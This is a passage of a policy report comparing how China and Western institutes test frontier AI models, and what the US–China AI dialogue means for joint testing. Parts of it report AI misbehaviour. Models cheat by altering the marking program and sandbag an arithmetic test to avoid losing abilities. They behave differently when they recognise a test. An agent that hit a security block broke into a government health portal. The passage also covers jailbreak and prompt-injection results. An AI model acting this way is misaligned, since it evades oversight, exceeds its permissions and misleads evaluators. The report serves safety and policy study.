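Even together, these conditions do not guarantee that a government will allow the product into its market. Britain's nuclear regulators accepted the design of the Chinese HPR1000 reactor, but the government objected to the reactor's owner.

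## How China and Western institutes test frontier AI

Most methods for testing frontier AI models are only a few years old, whereas drug and aircraft regulators had decades to develop theirs. Two competent teams can get very different results from the same model. Western institutes mainly test whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, whereas China's compulsory checks mainly concern the content a model produces for the public. Chinese laboratories have also begun to study the more extreme risks.

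### From a threat to a test result

In March 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published a test of whether AI models could attack a company's computer network. The evaluators started with a threat model, a description of who might cause harm and how. In this case, an attacker asks a model to break into a network and leaves it to work alone.

For the task, AISI used a practice network and divided the attack into 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. Nobody was defending the network, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms, so a high score would not prove that a model could break into a well-defended company.

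Evaluators also need access to the right version of a model. If the public version refuses to attack anything, they learn about its safeguards but not its abilities. A developer can solve this by giving them a version with fewer safeguards.

How well a test elicits a model's abilities depends partly on how long the model may work. AISI measured this in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and scores had still not leveled off.

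Finally, the evaluators have to turn many attempts into a score. With 10 million tokens, the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to 9.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The best single run by any model completed 22 steps. An attacker who can try many times may care more about the best run than the average.

In April, AISI reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, had completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the model's success rate is wide, from about 7% to 65%.

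Scoring is harder if a model cheats, for example by changing the program that marks its work. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks properly, cheats on 20 and fails the other 30. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. If the evaluators exclude those 20 tasks, the rate is 62.5% (50/80).

### How much the set-up changes the score

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, published scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize got the lower score with its standard harness and the higher one with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing what information is available to the model as it works.

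ARC Prize considers 62.7% the fair score for comparing developers because its standard harness favors none of them. An evaluator looking for dangerous abilities would have more reason to worry about the higher score, because a capable attacker would also use the best tools available.

METR, an American nonprofit, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR published three different time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and warned that the figures were not robust.

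METR had already said in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Longer tasks are expensive to add, partly because someone has to find out how long skilled people take to do them. The method therefore works worst for the strongest models, which governments most want to measure.

### Models that recognize a test

A model may also behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to tell the two apart. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and humans scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

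There is some evidence that a model can change its behavior when it recognizes a test, though recognition alone does not prove that it does. When Anthropic examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model remarked in about 13% of the records from one automated audit that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with such recognition, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests.

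A model can also do worse on a test on purpose. In 2024 the British evaluation group Apollo Research gave several models an arithmetic test, along with a document warning that a high score would lead developers to remove some of the models' abilities. Some of the models then got more questions wrong.

Evaluators try to make their tests look more like ordinary use, and they read the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. Neither method is complete, because a model can recognize a test without writing anything about it.

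### Western testing bodies and their authority

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. CAISI tests unreleased American models under voluntary agreements with their developers. It signed the first of these agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Its tests mainly cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

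Britain's AISI also depends on voluntary access. In December 2025 it said it had found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested, though the work was getting harder. For two models released six months apart, the time its experts needed to defeat the safeguards against biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours. These times depend on the experts' skill as well as on the model.

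The European Union has legal powers that the American and British institutes lack. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand access to a model, appoint outside experts to test it and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

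A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet these duties. Those who sign it must assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation
- loss of human control

Developers still do most of the testing themselves, although the code generally expects them to bring in independent evaluators.

#### Joint testing exercises

Ten governments and institutions, including the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan and Singapore, founded an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. China was not a founding member. In December 2025 the group dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

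The network's first exercise tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for general knowledge, invented facts and performance in several languages. The second covered ten languages, including Mandarin, and found that safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English. The third, published in July 2025, tested AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, for data leaks, fraud and cyberattacks.

These exercises aimed mainly to improve test methods, partly by showing how small differences in set-up affect results. Members did not use them to approve models, and none agreed to accept another's findings. The United States and Britain went further by jointly testing unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024.

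### What China checks before launch

In China, a company generally needs to pass a government check before it offers a generative AI service to the public. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require a security assessment and registration if a service could influence public opinion or mobilize people. The rules do not cover models that a company uses only for its own research.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, runs the process with its local offices. The company submits its own assessment, and officials can test the model with their own questions. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that many of these questions concerned politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping.

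The detailed requirements come from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. It issued a technical document in February 2024, then largely carried it over into a national standard, GB/T 45654, which took effect in November 2025. The "T" means the standard is recommended, but companies still have a strong reason to follow it because it shows them how to prepare for the compulsory assessment.

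The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups. The first covers content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the government. The other four cover discrimination, commercial violations such as stealing trade secrets, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

The company must write at least 2,000 test questions that cover all 31 risks. It then checks a sample of at least 1,000 answers, and at least 90% of them must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of forbidden questions, and it may refuse no more than 5% of a set of questions it should answer. The 5% limit discourages companies from passing by making the model refuse everything.

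These pass marks suit a service whose ordinary answers matter most, but they would be a poor defense against someone seeking help with a weapon. If a model gives dangerous help in 5% of attempts and each attempt is independent, a person who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of getting dangerous help at least once (1 − 0.95⁵⁰).

| | China's generative AI standard | Western dangerous-capability tests |
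|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Forbidden, discriminatory or unreliable content | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control |
| Usual method | Large samples of questions and answers | Long tasks, expert questions and attempts to defeat safeguards |
| Pass mark | At least 90% acceptable answers, 95% refusals of forbidden questions | No common pass mark |
| Who tests | The company, then the regulator | The developer, sometimes with a government institute or outside experts |
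| Legal force | Recommended, but supports a compulsory assessment | A duty in the EU, voluntary for CAISI and AISI |

### Chinese work on extreme risks

TC260's 2024 document also told companies to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological and chemical weapons, but it did not set a test for any of these dangers.

The committee covered them at greater length in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which it first published in September 2024 and had updated to version 3.0 by 2026. Version 2.0, from September 2025, was already close to Western institutes on the main risks. It covered the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the possibility of people losing control of advanced systems. The framework is guidance, so it does not require a company to pass a weapons test before launching a chatbot.

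Several other Chinese institutions work on these risks. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of universities and research bodies launched in February 2025, presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. It has no power to approve models. Its members include CAICT, the state institute whose laboratory lost its American recognition. CAICT runs safety benchmarks for AI models. It also helped organize voluntary commitments, signed by 17 Chinese companies in December 2024, that include testing their models for dangerous weaknesses.

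Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, has done the Chinese work that most resembles Western testing for dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 it published a framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, that set "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" to mark unacceptable risk. The lab then tested Chinese and American models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication.

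No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks, but the researchers could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. The results are now old for a fast-moving field, but they show that Chinese researchers chose to measure many of the same dangers as their Western counterparts, without any agreement between governments.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

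CAISI can test Chinese companies' open-weight models without their permission, because anyone can download and run them. Chinese institutes cannot do the same with the leading American models, which developers run on their own servers and do not officially offer in China.

In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI found larger differences in security.

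- Agents are vulnerable to instructions that an attacker hides in an email or web page. On average, agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those using American models to follow such instructions.
- With a common technique for defeating safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

DeepSeek had published its own safety results earlier that month and acknowledged that its R1 model was much safer with the company's separate filtering system than without it. CAISI ran the downloaded models on its own computers, without DeepSeek's online filters. That fairly tested what anyone can do with a downloaded model, but it may exaggerate the risk to people who use DeepSeek's own service.

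CAISI also counted how often each model repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives that CAISI considered misleading. DeepSeek's models did so about four times as often as the American models. On some political questions, a Chinese model could not satisfy both this test and China's rules on core socialist values.

Eric Hartford, an American developer who adapts open models, replied that CAISI had found no hidden malicious code in the DeepSeek models and had presented ordinary weaknesses as a national threat. He was right that the evaluation was not evidence that the weaknesses were deliberate. But a company choosing a model for an agent would still want to know how easily an attacker could take over the agent.

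The two sides also disagree about how far behind Chinese models are. In 2026 CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, while DeepSeek's technical report put the gap at three to six months. The estimates depend on which tests each side chose, so they could differ even if both sides measured honestly.

Tensions between the US and China over Chinese models worsened that autumn. On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation (training one model on another's output). China called the accusation "groundless" (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

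### The US–China AI dialogue

The US and Chinese governments have started official talks on AI. Trump and Xi discussed an AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026, and SCMP's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that both sides worried about terrorists and criminals misusing the technology. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who also lead the trade talks, held the first round in the United States in September.

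After meeting He in New York on 20 September, Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Boston 25 News' *Bessent* (2026). Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that such a system would require the two sides only to recognize that they share some vulnerabilities, not to trust each other first. Sun suggested naming contacts and agreeing on how to classify incidents.

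Earlier direct lines between the US and Chinese governments have a poor record. In 1999, American officials could not reach Chinese officials after US planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. AI companies have no role in the proposed system, although they may be the first to learn of an incident.

#### The September summit

Trump and Xi approved the channel in Washington later that week. In a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November. China's version, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), contains the same commitments but uses the ordinary term "artificial intelligence", and neither version mentions testing.

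Trump and Xi described their aims differently. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi said at the White House that AI must always remain under human control.

#### Bessent's statement on testing

Bessent made his remark about exchanging best practices for pre-release testing in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected a similar exchange on keeping humans in command of AI, but warned that the two countries' approaches would "not always converge", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

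This went further than the September announcements, but it was one government's expectation and not a joint commitment.

#### Shenzhen and after

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI safety risks. This Chinese account does not mention testing or an exchange of methods.

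The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what they would be or when and how they would apply. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. No written statement after the talks included that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

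Competition continued throughout these talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent also called Chinese models "dangerous" and said attackers were using them.

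UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that China and the United States had set the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November and were preparing for it within their trade consultations. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

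## Whether frontier AI evaluation meets those conditions

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI risks, but not to test models together. Seven conditions seemed to help rivals agree on testing in other fields. Frontier AI comes closest to meeting one of them, a shared fear of accidents. It meets the others only partly, and falls furthest short for the tests that matter most to national security.

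### Market access

Drug companies and aircraft makers accept foreign reviews because they want to sell abroad. AI developers have a similar reason in countries that buy both Chinese and American models. A bank in Brazil may choose between the two, and either developer could benefit from a good result on a test that both governments respected. The competition is close. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate from October that the best Chinese models were about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, down from 15% earlier in the year.

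American and Chinese developers have much less to gain in each other's home markets, because a good score on a cyberattack test would not remove the barriers they face there. The leading American developers do not officially offer their models in China, and in September 2025 Anthropic also barred companies elsewhere that are majority-owned by Chinese firms. China requires registration and a check of political content before a public launch. Both governments restrict transfers of sensitive personal data, which a foreign AI service would often need to collect, and the United States limits China's access to advanced chips.

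Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the learned numbers needed to run a model. Foreign evaluators can therefore test these models freely, which gives them less reason to negotiate. CAISI has already tested DeepSeek's models without offering China anything in return. Chinese evaluators would gain more from an agreement because they cannot download the leading American models.

Market access is thus a weak incentive between the two countries. Other governments could strengthen it by requiring the same test of every supplier, much as strict emission rules in one large market can change the cars that manufacturers build for other markets.

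### Shared loss from accidents

CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI "拐点"？* (2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent collecting Australian medical data ran into a security block and found its own way into a government health portal, where it obtained internal files and tried to write to the server. Such an accident could also happen on computers outside the United States and Australia. In *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？*, 李 argues that all of humanity would bear the consequences of a serious AI accident and that no country can safely learn by trial and error. 李 heads a technology institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security.

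Xi has expressed a similar concern. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes his call to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI, an American institute that campaigns on AI risk, collected such statements to show that China is willing to cooperate, so it probably left out less encouraging ones.

However, AI has not had an accident comparable to Chernobyl, and AI accidents are harder to trace than a nuclear accident that leaves fallout. If an attack shuts down a hospital's computers, investigators may need weeks to learn whether a criminal, a foreign government or a runaway AI agent was responsible. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, but a government under attack may not believe a rival that says it was an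 accident.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which incidents were serious enough to report to each other. Fear of accidents is a good reason to build an incident-reporting system but a weaker reason to share tests, since governments kept licensing their own reactors even after Chernobyl.

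### Measurement that ages quickly

If governments had set a danger threshold just above the best score on AISI's practice network in March 2026, a newer model would have exceeded it in April. By comparison, an international standard usually takes about three years to write, and China had five years to adopt some of the ICH's drug guidelines.

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) warned in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that rapid progress would make it difficult for an international body to set standards that keep up with the risks.

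The rules for running and reporting a test can outlast the test. Evaluators can agree to state the exact model version, the number of attempts, the tools the model had and its token limit. These rules would still apply if evaluators replaced an easy practice network with a harder one. 3GPP handles change similarly by issuing its mobile standards in numbered releases.

Even under agreed rules, measurements could be unreliable, because a model may behave differently if it recognizes a test and neither side knows how to rule this out. According to China Daily, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested this as a subject for technical exchanges, along with tests for loss of control. His suggestion makes sense, because a government gains nothing from misleading test results on its own country's models.

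### Verification and secrets

An evaluator can learn a lot about a model by giving it questions and tasks, without seeing its weights. *Time to Act* (Wallin and Reddie, 2023) says that researchers can also publish a method for testing a model without revealing how its developer made it powerful. AI companies already do this when they publish safety research but keep their training methods secret.

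Access of this kind still carries a risk for the developer, because someone who can send a model enough questions can use its answers to train a rival. The US government has accused Chinese companies of doing this. Handing over the weights would be far riskier, because anyone with a copy and enough computers could run the whole model. A drug regulator, by contrast, can't start making a drug from the sample it receives.

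The foreign evaluator also has to know that the model it tested is the one the public uses. Even with Huawei's cooperation, Britain spent years trying to match the company's source code to the software running in British networks. An American developer could change a model, its filters or its instructions in an afternoon after the test.

Governments have rejected verification for similar reasons before. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) describe how the United States rejected a proposal to verify the Biological Weapons Convention because it could have exposed companies' confidential information. The treaty has no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it with a secret weapons program that became known only through defectors.

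AI evaluation therefore meets this condition for models with public weights and for general test methods, but not yet for the strongest closed models.

### A forum and support at home

China and the United States have several forums for talks. Both can take part in the ISO/IEC committee on AI, which Wallin and Reddie recommend because technical discussion is already normal there. Their governments also set up a dialogue in September. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and Brookings have held 14 unofficial dialogues on AI and security since October 2019.

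The United States and China have not agreed to develop tests for dangerous AI abilities through the international network of testing institutes, their official dialogue or the United Nations. The network began without China, and the dialogue has not committed either country to work on testing. China would prefer a larger role for the United Nations, but the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralized international control of AI.

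Harmonization is also easier when domestic reformers want outside rules, as they did when China joined the ICH. Chinese standards writers have already added loss of control and weapons to their guidance, and shared tests could help them turn these broad warnings into something a laboratory can measure. But Chinese officials can write such tests without American help. A US president who does not want to regulate AI has little reason to cite foreign rules to justify tightening American ones.

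### Military value

Some military questions are easy to agree on because agreement reveals nothing about either side's systems. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and neither had to show the other a computer system. Military mistakes can also harm both sides. CCTV News, citing CNN, reported that a chatbot led an American analyst to misidentify a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material, and that American forces were preparing to board the ship when an officer checked the analyst's finding.

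But the most capable AI models have direct military uses. In early 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a strategy to make the armed forces "AI-first" in training, intelligence and combat. A test of whether a model can break into a network measures something close to a weapon, which a nuclear safety review does not. The better the model is at breaking in, the worse the result is for safety, and both governments employ people who would want to use such a model.

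The narrow gap in AI between the two countries makes restraint harder. Chris McGuire, a former American security official quoted by VOA, argued that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He thought the September summit's modest results might be near the limit of what the relationship allows.

The military value of the capabilities being tested is probably the most serious obstacle, because better test methods cannot remove it. This obstacle is much greater for tests of cyberattack and weapons capabilities than for tests of whether a model deceives its own developer.

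### Proposals that borrow from other fields

Researchers and officials have proposed several ways around these obstacles. The more ambitious ones depend on conditions that China and the United States do not currently meet.

#### Certifying countries

*International governance of civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) draws partly on aviation to propose an international organization that would certify countries instead of individual models or companies. The organization would check whether a country's AI regulation met international standards. Other countries could then refuse to import products made with AI from an uncertified country and stop selling that country advanced chips.

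This resembles ICAO's audits of aviation authorities, whose results other countries act on. The main advantage for rivals is that auditors can examine laws, staff and procedures without access to a model's weights.

An audit of a regulator can't show whether a particular model is dangerous. A system of these audits could also take a long time to build. ICAO began its audits 55 years after countries signed the Chicago Convention. And the threat of lost trade would have little effect if China and the United States had already closed their markets to each other's AI.

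A related model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), whose members agree on rules against money laundering and review one another. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that this model could help align national rules on AI computing without a formal treaty. But in Simmons's account, rules on money laundering spread through pressure from the dominant country, and the United States could not easily pressure China in the same way.

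#### An "IAEA for AI"

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out one of the more detailed versions of this idea, in which a new agency would grow out of the existing network of testing institutes.

1. The institutes run the first tests of frontier models.
2. They develop their network.
3. Governments agree on safeguards at AI summits.
4. The agency begins to monitor whether countries follow the safeguards.
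5. It tries out audits and inspections of data centers.

A country could import the most advanced chips only if the agency approved its regulation. Belfield argues that this would be easier to enforce than controls on nuclear goods, because many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, while each of the nuclear goods he considers has between six and 59. He assumes that the strongest models will continue to need enormous amounts of computing power, and accepts that the plan would be much less attractive if developers found a way to train them with less.

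The reward may not suit China. Washington would have to reopen a trade it has been restricting, and Beijing would have to trust Washington not to close it again. The agency would also combine safety reviews with safeguards inspections, which the IAEA keeps separate.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear policy. Critics of the analogy point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect, comes mostly from private companies and changes quickly, and that governments disagree about its risks.

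A chip agreement that began with the United States and its allies could also look to China like an attempt to preserve American dominance. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it, according to one interpretation that Hatz cites, because it seemed designed to preserve that dominance.

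Hatz defends the comparison anyway, arguing that a nuclear policy that would not work for AI can still teach something. That is a fair reason to study the IAEA, but not to copy it. Ho and colleagues, some of whom worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, included the IAEA among their models but expected adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be "highly difficult".

#### A framework under the United Nations

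The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) came from a program led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. Contributors included Tencent, Shanghai AI Lab and several Western academics, but the writing group consisted of Chinese research bodies and the Beijing-based conference itself.

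The report draws on international bodies in other fields and proposes a global system centered on the United Nations. It argues that differences in countries' levels of development and priorities have fragmented AI governance. It also criticizes export controls, which it says have not effectively stopped AI from spreading and may weaken the countries that impose them.

UN-wide membership would give poorer countries a say they lack in a group of chip producers. But broad membership cannot make a rival open its laboratories or accept a shared verdict, as WHO's vaccine listings showed. An American government that rejects central control of AI would be unlikely to accept a UN test result.

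#### Choosing what to share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines which kinds of technical cooperation would be least risky. It considers whether cooperation could make AI more powerful in general, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets or give someone a chance to do harm, such as by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

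The researchers judge verification research and protocols (written procedures and best practices) easier than the other areas. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. The researchers consider shared infrastructure and joint evaluations harder, but do not advise against them.

Even verification carries some risk. Inspectors who count the chips in a data center may also see its security systems, and a partner could design a verification tool that it knows how to fool. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people who find flaws.

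The ranking is useful because it separates writing a test procedure from jointly running the test. Bessent's proposed exchange of "best practices" for testing falls into the easier group. But the ranking considers the risks of cooperation, not its benefits, so the easiest work to share may not be the most valuable.

#### Common terms for risks

Liu Chong, who directs a center for technology and strategy at CICIR, made a more modest proposal after the September 2026 summit. As 최 reports in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, he wants the two countries to agree on terms that governments, companies and researchers would all understand. They would settle three questions in particular:

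- when a model's independence becomes dangerous
- what kind of model behavior counts as a security incident
- when growing risk should make a developer slow or stop training

Neither country would have to share model weights or core technology, or copy the other's industrial policy. Liu prefers adjusting the response as the risk changes over setting fixed "red lines", because AI is developing too quickly for a clear boundary. He also wants American companies to take the lead in disclosing risks, since many of their best models are closed.

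The proposal resembles ISO/IEC's vocabulary for product testing, and it is more likely to succeed than the larger plans because it requires little trust. Some of the preparatory work has also been done by the unofficial dialogue between Tsinghua and Brookings, which has produced three reports on AI terms from each side.

Agreeing on terms would not enable either country to determine whether a model is dangerous, and even that agreement may be difficult. On 29 September Trump ordered the US government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to CCTV News. Chinese statements still use "artificial intelligence".

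### A cyberattack test at four levels

Suppose China and the United States both want to know whether a new model can break into a company's network without human help. Each puts the model on a practice network, lets it work alone and counts how many steps of the attack it completes. The table shows how far they could cooperate at each level of acceptance.

| Level | What they could share | What each would do itself | What security would rule out |
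|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shared terms and methods | Definitions of a step, an attempt and a success, and rules for reporting tools, tokens and cheating | Choose tasks and run them | The best attack tools and prompts |
| 2. Common written requirements | A rule that developers must run such a test before release, with a minimum number of attempts | Build the practice network and enforce the rule | Copies of real networks |
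| 3. Acceptance of foreign test data | Scores, model versions and edited records of attempts | Repeat the test where possible and judge the risk | Weights of closed models and unpublished software flaws |
| 4. Acceptance of a foreign decision | Possibly notice that a release is coming | Decide whether to allow the model | Relying on the rival to report its own model's attack ability |

#### Terms and software

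Level 1 is achievable. The two sides could even use the same software to run the test, which would reduce differences caused by the set-up. Bucknall and colleagues name Inspect, from Britain's AISI, and Moonshot, from Singapore, as general tools that probably would not expose sensitive national infrastructure.

It would not remove those differences, because each side would keep its best elicitation methods secret. Prompts and tools that bring out everything a model can do in an attack are also useful to an attacker. If American evaluators get a model through 28 steps and Chinese evaluators get it through 15, the lower score does not make the higher one wrong. It would be sensible to treat the higher score as the least the model can do.

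#### The practice network

At level 2, each government would want the test to resemble the networks it has to protect. But a realistic copy of a Chinese power company's network would show Americans how to attack it. Bucknall and colleagues make a similar point about research on risks to a country's digital infrastructure, which may require detailed knowledge of that country's systems.

The two sides could instead write a shared description of an invented company's network. It might have 50 computers, two levels of administrator and software flaws that the manufacturers have already published and fixed. Each side would build its own version and keep a second, more realistic network that it doesn't share. The shared test would be less informative about real attacks, but the two sides could discuss the result.

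#### Foreign results

At level 3, China could publish its results for an open-weight Chinese model, and CAISI could download the model and repeat the test. Both sides would need to make many attempts to tell whether their results agreed. Suppose the model succeeds 45% of the time and each side makes ten attempts. Even if both run the test correctly, their totals will differ by three or more successes about 26% of the time. With 100 attempts each, a gap of 30 successes would be extremely unlikely to arise by chance, so it would point to a difference in the model version or the set-up.

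A closed American model would be much harder to check. Chinese evaluators would need a version with fewer safeguards, which no American developer is likely to give a foreign government. The developer could send a score and part of the test record, but it would have to remove any working attack on software that people still use. The removed passages might be the ones that show whether the model succeeded honestly or cheated.

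Laboratory accreditation would help only a little. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of countries' policies, tracks whether a country's national accreditation body belongs to an international recognition arrangement. Such an arrangement can give some assurance that a laboratory is competent, but it does not show whose orders the laboratory might follow, which was the FCC's concern.

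#### The decision to release

Level 4 is not achievable for this test. If a Chinese or American agency found that a model from its own country was very good at carrying out attacks, it might restrict the model's release and quietly pass it to the security services. Even the allied testing institutes, which trust one another far more, have not agreed to accept each other's findings.

### Could shared tests do harm?

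One objection is that cooperation on tests would spread dangerous knowledge. Wallin and Reddie answer that a method for assessing safety is separate from the methods that make a model perform well. Their answer is convincing for many tests, including checks on whether a model follows instructions, but less so for tests of cyberattack ability. A developer can also use a practice network with automatic scoring to train a model, by letting it attack the network thousands of times and reinforcing whatever earns a high score.

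The risk depends on how much detail the two sides exchange. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues note that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. According to research by Jeffrey Ding, which Hatz summarizes, more complex nuclear safety technology requires closer cooperation and more trust. By that standard, governments could exchange reporting rules and simple invented tasks, but should keep their hardest attack tasks and any unpublished flaws to themselves.

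Another objection is that an agreed test could make a weak result look respectable. Two governments that want a diplomatic success may choose a test that every current model passes, and companies may then advertise the result as proof of safety. The favorable 2007 review of Japan's nuclear regulator is some reason to worry about this. Bucknall and colleagues also warn that politics can damage the scientific quality of shared protocols.

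Governments can limit this danger by publishing scores and test conditions without a pass mark, and by continuing to run their own, harder tests. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said at the Brookings event covered by China Daily that standards and guidelines were more realistic than arms control, partly because negotiators lack the data for arms control. Even a weak common test could supply some of that data if both sides reported failures as well as successes. The common test would do more harm than good if either government stopped its own testing because the other had approved a model.

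Political content poses a separate problem of legitimacy, because neither government could endorse the other's test. 3GPP avoids similar arguments by not debating options that national law requires. An AI agreement could go further and exclude political content. Each government would keep its own rules on speech, and the common test would cover only dangers that both recognize.
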